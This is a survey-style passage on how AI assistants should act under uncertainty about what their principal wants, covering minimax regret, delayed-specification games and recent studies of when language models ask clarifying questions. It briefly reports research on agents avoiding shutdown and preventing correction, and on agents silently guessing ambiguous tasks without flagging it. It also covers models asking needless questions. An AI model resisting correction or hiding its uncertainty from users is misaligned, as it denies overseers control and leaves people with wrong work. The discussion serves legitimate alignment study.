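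A real principal and assistant won't share a prior exactly, but they may not need to. On matters of taste, the assistant can adopt the principal's score. Nayebi's definition of agreement treats both sides alike, so it would also count the principal coming to share the assistant's mistaken view as success.

The bounds are much larger when agents have limited computing power. Nayebi considers agents who estimate one another's beliefs by sampling and must be hard to distinguish from ideal Bayesian reasoners. For two such agents with a common prior, one objective and very loose accuracy requirements, the upper bound is about $10^{10^{13}}$ basic operations. This bound is for one method, so it doesn't show that agreement has to take that long.

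A separate lower bound shows that such methods can need a number of samples exponential in $D$. The proof uses a state so rare that the agents are unlikely to sample it. For example, an assistant that learns about a principal by simulating typical trips would need to simulate about a million to encounter a problem that occurs on one trip in a million. Nayebi infers that assistants will inevitably exploit gaps like this in what they have learned about people's wishes. But the bound applies only to agents that rely on sampling, and a principal could describe a rare but serious problem, such as a severe nut allergy, in one sentence.

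The assistant might still fail to ask about it. If it thinks the chance of such an allergy is one in a million and counts a reaction as a loss of 1,000, it will value the question at no more than 0.001. But if one principal in 50 actually has the allergy, the question could be worth as much as 20.

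## What should an assistant do when the ambiguity remains?

An assistant may have to act before it knows what the principal wants. The principal may be asleep, or an answer may be worth less than the interruption. If the assistant does not know what errors the principal makes, even unlimited evidence may not reveal what the principal wants. Choosing a default is then a decision problem in which the assistant must pick one action for a whole set of reward functions that might be correct.

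### Three rules that can disagree

Suppose the assistant must book something for the principal's free evening before the box office closes. Option A is an opera ticket, worth 10 if the principal loves opera (the first reward) and 0 if not (the second reward). Option D is a table at a familiar restaurant, worth 1 either way.

The worst-case rule, or maximin, picks the option with the highest minimum payoff. Minimax regret compares each option with the best one under each reward, and picks the option with the smallest maximum shortfall. Expected value picks the option with the highest average payoff, weighted by the probability of each reward.

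| Rule | Opera (A) | Restaurant (D) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest payoff | 0 | 1 | D |
| Largest regret | 1 | 9 | A |
| Expected value, first reward has probability 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | D |
| Expected value, first reward has probability 0.5 | 5 | 1 | A |

Maximin would choose the restaurant even if the opera might be worth a million, while minimax regret would choose the opera even if only one principal in a million loved it. Maximizing expected value avoids both extremes by choosing the opera only when the probability that the principal loves it exceeds 0.1, but the assistant needs a probability it can trust.

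The rules' choices also depend on the zero point and scale of each reward. Adding 5 to both payoffs under the second reward makes maximin switch to the opera, because the lowest payoffs are now 5 for the opera and 1 for the restaurant. The other two rules don't change their choices. Dividing the first reward by 20 makes the largest regrets 1 for the opera and 0.45 for the restaurant, so minimax regret switches to the restaurant. Expected value switches too, even at a probability of 0.5. Behaviour often doesn't determine the zero point or scale of a reward function, so the assistant may have to get them from another source.

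Minimax regret is also odd in that adding an option can change the assistant's decision even if the assistant doesn't choose that option. Suppose there is also a boxing match, worth −5 to a principal who loves opera and 12 to one who doesn't. The largest regrets are now 12 for the opera, 11 for the restaurant and 15 for the boxing, so the assistant books the restaurant. Without the boxing match, it would have booked the opera.

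### Regret over many steps

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) applies minimax regret to MDPs with imprecise rewards. The assistant knows the states, actions and transition probabilities, but knows only that the reward function $r$ lies in a bounded set $\mathcal{R}$ defined by linear inequalities. These inequalities can come from limits set by an expert, from the principal's answers, or from observed behaviour, using the inequalities of inverse reinforcement learning.

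We can describe a policy by a list $f$ that gives the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. Its value is then the sum $r \cdot f$, and the minimax regret is

$$\min_{f}\; \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\; \max_{g}\; (r \cdot g - r \cdot f).$$

From right to left, $g$ is the best policy for a given reward, $r$ is the reward under which $f$ falls furthest short of that policy, and the assistant chooses $f$ to make this shortfall as small as possible. If the remaining shortfall is $\delta$, no other policy can beat the assistant's by more than $\delta$, whichever reward in the set is correct.

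Regan and Boutilier compute this by constraint generation. The assistant finds the best policy against a short list of rewards, searches all of $\mathcal{R}$ for the reward under which that policy has the most regret, adds that reward to the list, and repeats. In the example with just the opera and the restaurant, suppose the assistant starts with the restaurant. Its regret is highest, at 9, if the principal loves opera, so that reward goes on the list. The best policy against that reward alone is the opera, which has no regret under it but a regret of 1 if the principal doesn't like opera, so the second reward goes on the list too. The best policy against both is to book the opera with probability 0.9, which gives an average regret of 0.9 under either reward. No other reward gives this policy more regret, so the procedure stops.

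The assistant can also stop early. The regret against the short list is a lower bound on the true minimax regret, and the current policy's largest regret is an upper bound, so the gap between them is the most that further rounds could reduce the largest regret. In tests on random MDPs with ten states and five actions, this gap shrank quickly in the first few rounds.

### Why regret is harder to compute than the worst case

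If the assistant will learn nothing more, maximising expected value is easy. The value of a policy is linear in the reward, so the assistant can average the possible reward functions and solve a single MDP.

Maximin is also tractable in an MDP given as a table. For a fixed policy, finding the worst reward is a linear program. Duality turns that program into a maximisation, which the assistant can combine with its search for a policy to get one linear program of polynomial size.

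Minimax regret doesn't simplify in this way. *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2009) proves that computing the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard when the rewards are uncertain. The hard part is finding the reward that gives a policy the most regret, because the reward and a rival policy must be chosen together. For a fixed policy, regret is a convex function of the reward, so it is highest at a corner of $\mathcal{R}$. With separate upper and lower limits on 50 rewards, $\mathcal{R}$ has $2^{50}$ corners, or about a quadrillion. Linear programming can minimize such a function but can't, in general, maximize it.

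Regan and Boutilier search for the worst reward with a mixed-integer program that has a yes/no variable for every state and action, which is practical only for small MDPs. Letting those variables take fractional values makes the program linear and much faster to solve, and in their tests the average error in the minimax regret was well under 10%. But any error is an underestimate of regret, so an assistant that relies on this approximation may treat a policy as safer than it is.

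An assistant with a best guess at the reward can avoid the hard problem by weighing value under that guess against worst-case value. Xu and Mannor showed in earlier work that parametric linear programming can find every efficient compromise between the two when only the rewards are uncertain. In the opera example, if the best guess is that the principal loves opera, the assistant should book it whenever value under that guess gets more than a tenth of the weight.

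### Using regret to choose questions

The largest regret also limits how much further information could be worth. If the assistant's policy has a largest regret of $\delta$, learning the exact reward function would improve the outcome by at most $\delta$. The opera has a largest regret of 1, so if asking has a penalty above 1, booking the opera is better than asking, whatever the probabilities. Maximin gives no such limit, because it guarantees a payoff of 1 from the restaurant but doesn't measure the 9 that the principal may be missing out on.

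Regan and Boutilier use questions of the form "Is this reward at least $b$?" Few people could answer that directly, but an assistant can rephrase it as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. Suppose the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0. To find out whether the old-town hotel is worth at least 0.6, the assistant can ask whether the principal would choose it over a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst. If the principal isn't sure, the assistant can infer that the value is close to 0.6.

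One way to choose a question is to ask about the reward with the widest range of possible values and set $b$ at the midpoint of that range. The other method tested multiplies each range by how often the assistant's current policy, or the rival policy that gives it the most regret, would collect that reward. This keeps the assistant from asking about hotels that neither policy would use.

With 50 unknown rewards, the second method reduced the largest regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, when the total width of the ranges was still 67.8% of its starting value. Asking about the widest range reduced the total width to 15.6%, but regret fell more slowly. The assistant found a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions and needed the rest to prove it. Questions chosen by regret even led to better worst-case payoffs than questions chosen by maximin, except at the start.

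In a simulated computing centre with 900 combinations of state and action, regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the combinations. Software would have answered the questions in that application, but a person booking a holiday would probably stop answering long before the 200th. People may also confuse the immediate reward of a state with its long-term value, a problem that Regan and Boutilier leave open. For example, someone might rate an early arrival highly because it leaves time for a walk.

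### When only a few policies could be optimal

The worst reward is easier to find when only a few policies are nondominated, meaning optimal for at least one reward in $\mathcal{R}$. The rival policy that gives the assistant the most regret is always nondominated, so the assistant can solve a small linear program for each nondominated policy and take the largest result.

*Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) gives an algorithm that lists every nondominated policy. It takes a policy already on the list, changes its action in one state, and uses linear programming to look for a reward under which the changed policy has higher value than every policy on the list. If it finds one, it adds the optimal policy for that reward. The list is complete when no such reward exists for any one-state change to any listed policy. The running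 time is polynomial in the size of the MDP and the number of nondominated policies, so minimax regret can be computed in polynomial time whenever that number is polynomial in the size of the MDP.

The number depends more on how many separate quantities determine the reward than on how many states there are. With two such quantities, going from 4 states to 64 raised the average number of nondominated policies only from about 3 to 11. With 64 states and a varying number of reward quantities, the averages were:

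| Reward quantities | Nondominated policies | Time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

A principal with 20 wishes would be well beyond the end of this table. Oh and Kim (2011) note in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* that, in the worst case, every policy that picks one action per state might be nondominated. With just ten states and five actions, there are 9,765,625 such policies.

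Oh and Kim's algorithm finds the nondominated policies faster but does not reduce their number. The rewards that make a given policy optimal form a region with flat sides, and the inequalities of inverse reinforcement learning describe those sides. The algorithm crosses each side into the neighbouring region, finds the policy that is optimal there, and continues until it has visited every region. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of nondominated policies.

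An incomplete list may be good enough. If, for every reward, the best policy on the list is within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy overall, the assistant underestimates any policy's largest regret by at most $\varepsilon$, so the policy it chooses is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax regret. (Regan and Boutilier prove a weaker bound of $2\varepsilon$.) One of Oh and Kim's tests, with 64 states and four reward quantities, had about 10,700 nondominated policies on average. A faster, approximate version of their algorithm came within 1% of the minimax regret after finding about 840 of them, which took 33 seconds.

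The list can also change during a conversation. In Regan and Boutilier's *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, the assistant discards policies that the principal's answers have ruled out and uses the freed computing time to add more relevant ones. It stops asking questions when the minimax regret falls below an acceptable level. The method for building the list provides a value for $\varepsilon$, which the assistant should add to the calculated regret before deciding whether to stop.

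### Acting before the principal explains

So far, the assistant has had to choose a policy and keep to it. But often the principal will say later what they want, and the assistant only needs to behave well until then. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) models this as a delayed-specification assistance game. The principal reveals the whole reward function at a random time $t$ that doesn't depend on the assistant's actions, and the assistant learns nothing about it before then.

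Let $\bar R(s)$ be the average reward in state $s$ over all the possible reward functions. Let $\bar V(s)$ be the average value of acting optimally from $s$ once the reward function is known. Until time $t$, the assistant should act to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \gamma^i \bar R(s_i) + \gamma^t\, \bar V(s_t)\right].$$

The first part favours actions that are good on average now, while the second favours states from which the assistant could still do well whatever the principal turns out to want.

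Suppose the principal is in town for a long stay and is equally likely to prefer the station hotel or the old-town hotel. The preferred hotel is worth 1 a night and the other 0. The assistant can commit to one of them for the whole stay, which is worth 0.5 a night on average. Or it can book a plain room worth 0.3 a night and move the principal as soon as they state a preference. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a chance $p$ of hearing from the principal each night after the first, committing is worth 5 and waiting is worth

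$$\frac{0.3 + 9p}{0.1 + 0.9p}.$$

Waiting is better if $p$ is above about 4.4%, which means an average delay of less than 23 nights. If $p$ is 10%, waiting is worth 6.3. If $p$ is 2%, it is worth only 4.1, and the assistant should commit.

Turner and colleagues prove no new hardness result. They point out that solving POMDPs is PSPACE-hard in general, and then show that this one reduces to an ordinary MDP if $p$ is the same at every step. The MDP has the reward

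$$\bar R(s) + \frac{p}{1-p}\,\bar V(s)$$

and the discount factor $(1-p)\gamma$. With eight possible reward functions, the assistant solves eight MDPs to find $\bar V$ and then one more to choose its actions. Unlike QMDP, this calculation can allow for a long wait.

The problem is easy because the assistant's belief changes only once, from its initial probabilities to certainty. It stays easy even if $p$ isn't fixed. For example, if the principal will reply by a known deadline, the assistant can plan backwards from it. The problem becomes hard again when the evidence arrives in pieces, as in a hidden-goal MDP.

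### When is it safe to do nothing?

Doing nothing is an appealing default because some mistakes are irreversible. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its designers specified the wrong reward, and correcting the reward afterwards doesn't repair the equipment.

Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, gives an agent a reward for its task and subtracts a penalty when an action changes how well the agent could pursue other, randomly generated rewards, compared with doing nothing. Turner and colleagues tested this in two small grid worlds where the agent learned the true reward after ten steps. In the first, where an ordinary agent would push a box irreversibly into a corner, the agent with the penalty did better than the ordinary one for 780 of 1,000 random true rewards. In the second,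 where the danger was bumping into a person, it did better for only 493, and Turner and colleagues don't know why the results differed. They also haven't shown that the method solves their delayed-specification game.

In that game, inaction has no special status. An assistant could measure its flexibility against what it would have had by doing nothing, but this subtracts the same amount from every policy's value, so the best policy stays the same. Which policy is best depends on where each one leads, and doing nothing can lead to a bad outcome.

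For example, suppose the principal's passport is about to expire, and the assistant doesn't know whether they still want to travel next month. Renewing loses 1 either way. Doing nothing loses 100 if they want to travel and nothing if they don't. Renewing is the better choice under both maximin and minimax regret, and it also has the higher expected value if the chance that they want to travel is above 1%. Inaction is safer when nothing important will change before the principal can reply.

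The assistant may also have to act to keep options open. If both hotels are about to sell out, it can preserve the principal's choice by reserving a refundable room in each. But the same reasoning could lead it to reserve rooms in every hotel in town, leaving fewer for other travellers. Turner defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and proves that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

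The delayed-specification game leaves out part of this danger because the principal's message always arrives, and the assistant can't influence when. Turner and colleagues warn that a real assistant might prevent people from correcting it, or move too far away for them to reach it easily.

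## Do language-model assistants ask when they should?

Many assistants are now language models, programs that respond to written requests with text and sometimes with actions, such as running code. They rarely estimate how useful a user's answer would be before deciding whether to ask a question. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, they often guessed what an ambiguous request meant without mentioning the ambiguity, and some also asked needless questions about clear requests. Making a model compare asking with acting helped, as did training it on the results of its questions. The experiments tested models up to GPT-5.5. Companies have released stronger models since, so current ones may ask at different rates.

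### Comparing a question with an action

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a procedure that makes a language model estimate the value of information before it asks. In the paper's question-answering test, the model first lists five things the principal might mean and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. REVOIR then scales the scores to add up to 1 and uses them as probabilities.

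The model then drafts five possible questions. For each one, it simulates how a principal with each of the five intents would reply, updates its probabilities, and drafts the answer it would then give. It uses these 25 simulated exchanges to estimate how much each question would improve the final answer. It rates every draft answer against the possible intents, averages the ratings, and subtracts a penalty if the principal would have to read or write too many words.

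To estimate the value of acting now, the model drafts an answer without asking a question and rates it in the same way. If the principal can correct a wrong answer, REVOIR adds the probability of a correction times the value of the answer that would follow it. It sets the probability of a correction to one minus the probability of the most likely intent. The assistant asks only if the best question has a higher value than acting now.

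Suppose the assistant thinks the principal wants the station hotel with probability 0.6 and the old-town hotel with probability 0.4. The right hotel is worth 1, a question has a penalty of 0.10, and a correction has a penalty of 0.15. If the booking is final, acting is worth 0.60 and asking is worth 0.90, so the assistant asks. If the principal can correct the booking, acting is worth

$$0.6 + 0.4\,(1 - 0.15) = 0.94,$$

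and the assistant books the station hotel without asking.

REVOIR's estimate of how likely a correction is is crude. If one answer covered five equally likely meanings, the principal would have nothing to correct, but REVOIR would still put the chance of a correction at 80% and so overvalue acting. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it could miss the value of asking about both meetings in the river example.

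Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested the procedure on ambiguous factual questions. Another language model played the principal and scored the answers from 0 to 1. The table shows results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, when its first answer was final.

| Method | Questions asked | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 |
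| Ask until fairly certain of the intent | 3.9 | 0.522 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| Best of 20 ReAct responses | 5.6 | 0.564 |
| Reduce uncertainty about the intent, largest word budget | 9.1 | 0.536 |

ReAct is a common method in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions. REVOIR with the smallest budget did about as well as ReAct while asking half as many questions. The differences in correctness are small, but there was little room for improvement, since a model that was given the right answer and paraphrased it scored only 0.619. Generating 20 ReAct responses and selecting among them scored best but took much more computation.

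When the simulated principal could correct answers, only REVOIR needed fewer clarifications than before, counting both questions and corrections. Every other method needed more, and also asked more questions.

More reasoning didn't have the same effect as comparing the two options. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ReAct with GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" setting, the model asked very few clarifying questions, and its answers improved little and unevenly. They suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to write a better answer to the question as it had understood it.

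The gains were larger in a simulated kitchen, where the assistant cooks for a principal with hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. A model that earlier researchers had fine-tuned for this task satisfied 44% of the preferences. REVOIR used Llama-3.1-70B without further training. When its prompt described example principals, it satisfied 56.0% of preferences for new principals and 58.8% for principals among the examples, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned model. Without examples, it satisfied 49.5% and 51.5%, respectively. The comparison isn't exact, because the figures for the other methods come from an earlier paper in which assistants could ask questions while cooking, whereas REVOIR had to ask them all beforehand.

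### Guessing without saying so

A wrong guess does more damage when the result looks finished. In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents that build predictive models from data. In 51 tasks, they hid which column the agent should predict. In a bike-sharing task, for example, they renamed the "count" column "val_1", added a decoy, "val_2", with the same distribution of values, and changed the instruction to "predict value". In another 61 tasks, they left the data unchanged but removed the scoring measure.

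Five agents attempted the tasks: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. They predicted the wrong column in 39% to 63% of runs, about as often as if they had guessed between two columns, and they had no good way to do better on their own. The more worrying result is that no agent flagged the ambiguity in more than 4% of its final answers, so a principal who received a working model that predicted the wrong column would usually have had no warning.

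Letting the agent ask one question recovered much of the performance lost to ambiguity. GPT-5.4 scored 0.61 on the original column tasks, 0.32 on the ambiguous versions, and 0.52 when it could ask. The agents could therefore use the missing information, but they were poor at deciding when to ask for it.

Stoisser and colleagues tried one prompt that encouraged questions and one that discouraged them. With the first, agents asked about most ambiguous tasks but also about many clear ones. On clear column tasks, 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's questions were about style. With the second, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Nano always silently chose a default instead of asking about a missing measure, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did the same in all but 5% of cases.

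In one exception to this pattern, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 94% of the ambiguous column tasks and none of the clear ones when given the prompt that discouraged questions. So at least one model could reliably detect one kind of ambiguity, although no combination of model and prompt did well on both kinds.

*Ambig-DS* also treats asking as correct on every ambiguous task, with no penalty for the interruption. When the measure was missing, GPT-5.4's average score fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. A principal who strongly dislikes questions might prefer that loss to being asked, but the agents had no information about how much a question would bother the principal.

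### When uncertainty doesn't lead to a question

A model might fail to ask because it doesn't notice the ambiguity, or it might notice and answer anyway. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, studied this in a game based on shopping conversations. A customer asks something like "What size is that jacket?", and the assistant sees a list of the objects the customer could mean. It gains 1 point for identifying the right object, loses 1 for identifying a wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each question it asks.

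Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, first received only the instruction to act as a shopping assistant. On the development data, it asked a question in 45.5% of the cases that needed none and asked nothing in 74.6% of the ambiguous ones. On the 2,483 test cases, the figures were 51.9% and 73.9%. It scored 0.486 on average, less than the 0.584 it would have scored by never asking.

The first figure in each pair overstates how often the model sought needless clarification, because the scoring counted any reply that ended with a question mark. Most of these questions were offers to add the item to the customer's cart or to help with something else. The model's failure to ask about ambiguous objects is the clearer finding.

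The same model's probabilities contained some useful information about its uncertainty. Khebour and Krishnaswamy calculated the probability it assigned to each object and let it ask only when the highest was below 0.6. It then asked no questions in clear cases and failed to ask in 40% of ambiguous ones, which raised its average reward to 0.646. Similarly, *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Su and Cardie in which models often identified a question as ambiguous when asked about it, but otherwise simply answered it.

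A model can also be unaware of some of the possible meanings. Tang and colleagues give the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. They propose that a model answer if it knows one valid answer, ask if it knows several, and abstain if it knows none. To count the answers it knows, their method has the model list candidates, write a more specific question for each, and keep the candidates it gives again when asked that question. In most of their tests, this led to better choices than stating the rule in a prompt. But if the model knows only one of the films, a principal who meant the other would still get a wrong answer.

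Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, found both problems in a puzzle game. A person who can see the finished pattern tells a model which of 24 pieces to place, but only the model can see the pieces. When given turns from recorded games, with images of the pieces, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5 on 16.7% and GPT-5.5 on 6.2%.

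Only 53% of GPT-4.1's placements were right, but its raw output probabilities averaged 97% for the piece it placed. When Poelitz and colleagues separately asked it to divide its confidence among the pieces, it gave the placed piece about 55%. It could therefore report a realistic level of doubt overall, but that doubt rarely led it to ask a question.

As instructions became vaguer, all three models' reported uncertainty rose. When the researchers added pieces that looked like the right one, the models made many more mistakes, but their reported uncertainty hardly rose. Their confidence often moved from the right piece to a single look-alike. A method such as REVOIR would undervalue asking a question in these cases, because the model's probabilities would make it seem there was little to learn.

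### Will people correct the mistakes?

REVOIR skips questions when it predicts that the principal will correct a wrong answer. A study by Poelitz and colleagues suggests that people often won't. The researchers showed 210 participants recorded turns from the puzzle game and asked whether they would accept each placement. In four of the conditions, participants couldn't see where the model had put the piece and had to rely on its message.

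| Model's message | Wrong placements accepted | Right placements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 78% | 79% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| With a description, and doubt expressed on some wrong placements | 36% | 74% |
| With a description, and doubt expressed when the model reported uncertainty | 50% | 60% |

With the original messages, participants couldn't tell right placements from wrong ones. Expressions of doubt helped most when the researchers, who knew the answers, attached them only to mistakes. When the model's own reported uncertainty determined which placements got expressions of doubt, participants also rejected many correct placements.

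If the principal in the hotel example corrects only 22% of wrong bookings, acting is worth $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.22 \times 0.85 \approx 0.67$, much less than the 0.90 for asking. People would probably notice a wrong hotel more often than a puzzle piece they can't see, but an assistant that relies on corrections needs some evidence of how often people will correct it.

### Training a model to ask

Prompts gave researchers only rough control over when models asked questions. Two groups instead trained models on conversations with a simulated principal. The groups differed on what makes a question worthwhile.

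In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), Berant, Chen and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind trained a model whose input includes two penalties, one for asking a question and one for each word of its answer. The model can answer directly, give answers for several meanings of the request, or ask a clarifying question. Its reward is a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the final answer matches the correct one, minus the penalties.

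In training, one copy of Gemma 2 9B played the principal and another the assistant. For each request and pair of penalties, the researchers generated many conversations and found which sequence of actions earned the highest average reward across all the request's possible meanings. The assistant then learned from the best conversations that followed that sequence. Averaging matters because a lucky guess can earn a high reward in a single conversation.

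The table shows how often three models asked for clarification on ambiguous and clear factual questions as the penalty rose. The two Gemini models had only a prompt describing the penalties.

| Penalty for a question | Trained Gemma 2 9B | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.8% | 33.9% | 23.6% |
| 2 | 42.7% | 29.8% | 34.2% |
| 20 | 18.3% | 22.4% | 49.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often as the penalty for asking rose, while Gemini 3 Flash correctly asked less often. The trained model adjusted the most and also responded sensibly to penalties it hadn't seen in training. It was better at adjusting how often it asked than at choosing which requests to ask about. When the penalty rose from 0 to 20, only about half of its switches between asking and not asking were right for the request.

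*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) separates the decision to ask from the choice of question. Its method, CIGAsk, gives the model a bonus of 0.3 for asking about a request that the training data label as ambiguous. The model receives a penalty of 0.3 for answering an ambiguous request without asking, or for asking about a clear one.

A second reward depends on what the question achieved. A fixed copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer $y$ with and without the principal's reply $u$, and the information gain is

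$$\log P(y \mid u) - \log P(y \mid \text{no reply}).$$

If a reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, which CIGAsk multiplies by 0.3 to get a reward of about 0.33. A reply about seat colour would get no reward if it didn't change the answer. In one test, the principal requested a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table listed two years. An untrained model asked for "more context", learned nothing and gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the principal meant and answered correctly.

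On 1,952 questions about financial documents, a version of CIGAsk based on Qwen2.5-7B asked for clarification on 87.3% of the ambiguous questions and 26.0% of the clear ones. When trained without the bonus for deciding when to ask, it did so on only 17.1% of the ambiguous questions. Without the information-gain reward, it still asked on 76.3% of them, but its answers after asking were less accurate (0.700 instead of 0.768). The bonus therefore seems mainly to make the model ask when a question is ambiguous, while the information-gain reward mainly improves its answers after asking, although these figures come from a single training run of each version.

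About 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, and the assistant asks needless questions on 26% of the clear ones. Out of 100 requests, it would ask for clarification on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, so most of its questions would be unnecessary.

Berant and colleagues' model asked for clarification on 42.9% of ambiguous requests and 20.6% of clear ones from the same collection. These figures don't show which method is better, because they are averages over low and high penalties and come from a different selection of requests. CIGAsk has no input for how much a principal minds being interrupted, so it would treat a patient principal and a busy one alike.

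### Simulated principals and small problems

Apart from the puzzle study, the measurements above come from simulated principals. The shopping game's customer is a script that always gives the exact answer. In *Ambig-DS*, a language model answers truthfully whenever an agent asks about the missing information. CIGAsk learned from GPT-4o, which had access to the intended meaning of every request. Real people may misunderstand a question, answer a different one, or stop replying. They may also have no settled preference, like Wang's traveller choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona.

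Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked their simulated principal against people, who agreed with it about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. This supports the simulated decisions to accept or correct an answer, but doesn't show how real principals would respond to a series of questions. The researchers also chose the penalties for asking questions, so the results don't show how much people mind the interruptions. Even in the puzzle study, participants judged recorded turns, so their choices didn't affect what the model did next.

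These experiments measure behaviour and don't test the complexity theorems. Most of the problems were small. In the shopping game, the ambiguous training examples from real conversations had a median of four possible objects. In over 99% of its decisions, Khebour and Krishnaswamy's best trained system followed the rule of asking while more than one object remained possible. Computational hardness can't explain why the untrained model failed to ask in such cases. REVOIR compares a handful of questions that the model proposed and never searches for the best plan, so its results don't contradict the theorems.

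## Do bounded agents need built-in rules for asking and defaulting?

An assistant with limited time has to follow at least one rule that it did not work out for itself. For example, REVOIR compares asking with acting, but its designers set it to consider five possible intents and look only one question ahead. It is less clear whether an assistant needs any particular rule for asking or for falling back on a default. It may also be able to learn a rule instead of having one built in.

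### Deciding how long to think

Deciding whether to ask a question is a planning problem, because the question's value depends on what the assistant would do after each answer, including what it might ask next. Helping someone whose goal is hidden is PSPACE-complete in general. An assistant booking a flight also has to decide how long to think, because the fare may sell out in the meantime. That decision takes time too, so the assistant would first have to decide whether to make it, and so on.

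Suppose the assistant needs ten seconds to work out whether to ask, five seconds to decide whether those ten are worth taking, two and a half to decide whether the five are, and so on. The total is only 20 seconds, but if there is no highest level, the assistant can never start, because it must finish each decision before it starts the one below it. So at some level it has to follow a rule without first deciding whether to. It could compute a better rule tonight for tomorrow's bookings, but it would need an earlier rule to do that.

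This conclusion is safe but weak, because every computer program starts by running instructions it didn't compute. "Search every possible plan and follow the best one" is also a rule the assistant didn't compute, and it stops the regress just as well as "ask when in doubt".

The PSPACE-completeness theorem gives only limited support to the objection that exhaustive search takes too long, because it is about the worst case and doesn't show that ordinary requests are hard. With eight folders and one possible question, for example, an assistant can compute the exact value of asking almost instantly. The claim that assistants need shortcuts for ordinary requests requires evidence that those requests resemble the hard cases, or measurements of how long exact methods take on them.

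Even if hard cases are rare, the assistant may not recognise one until it has spent a long time on it, so it needs a rule for when to stop. Suppose each second of thinking loses 0.01, while asking a question loses 0.10 and always settles the matter. If the assistant doesn't know how long it would take to find the answer by thinking, it can think for ten seconds and then ask. If it would have found the answer within ten seconds, this rule does as well as perfect foresight. Otherwise it loses 0.20, when asking immediately would have lost 0.10. The rule therefore never loses more than twice as much as an assistant with perfect foresight, and no other fixed time limit guarantees a smaller multiple. Computer scientists call this the ski-rental problem, after a skier who must decide each day whether to rent or buy skis without knowing how many more days they will ski.

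The ten-second rule needs no probabilities and almost no computation, but the assistant must know the two penalties, and someone must be there to answer. If the principal is asleep, the assistant could fall back on a default, such as a refundable booking, when the time runs out.

*How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) traces the same regress in a theory of the human mind, resource-rationality, which holds that people make the best possible use of limited computing resources. Critics pointed out that accounting for the resources that thinking uses makes the optimisation problem harder. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, who developed the theory, replied that people solve the problem approximately, using heuristics (simple rules that usually work well). Choosing the right heuristic is another optimisation problem,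 so they added a heuristic for choosing heuristics. They suggest that for most decisions, evolution has already produced a good way to decide.

### Asking instead of reasoning

Van Arkel and colleagues ran the closest formal test of a built-in rule for asking. They simulated two kinds of agent that handle ambiguous messages. The first kind, pragmatic agents, reason about each other to work out what a message means. The second kind use other-initiated repair, in which the listener signals that something is unclear and the speaker clarifies it.

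Woensdregt's *Teaching* page, by one of the study's co-authors, describes the simulation as an extension of the Rational Speech Act framework. A standard version of the framework appears in *An Incremental Iterated Response Model of Pragmatics* (2018). Let $t(u,w)$ be 1 if message $u$ is true of option $w$ and 0 otherwise, and let $c(u)$ be the effort of saying $u$. Then

$$L_0(w \mid u) \propto t(u,w), \qquad S_1(u \mid w) \propto L_0(w \mid u)\,e^{-c(u)}, \qquad L_1(w \mid u) \propto S_1(u \mid w).$$

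The literal listener $L_0$ treats every option that fits the message as equally likely. The pragmatic speaker $S_1$ favours messages that would lead $L_0$ to the right option, and the pragmatic listener $L_1$ infers which option $S_1$ probably meant.

Suppose there are three hotels. The first is near the station, the second is near the station and has a pool, and the third is in the old town. The principal can say "near the station", "with a pool" or "in the old town", all with equal effort. A literal listener who hears "near the station" gives the first two hotels a probability of one half each. A pragmatic speaker who wants the first hotel always says "near the station", but one who wants the second says this only a third of the time, because "with a pool" is clearer. The pragmatic listener therefore gives the first hotel a probability of

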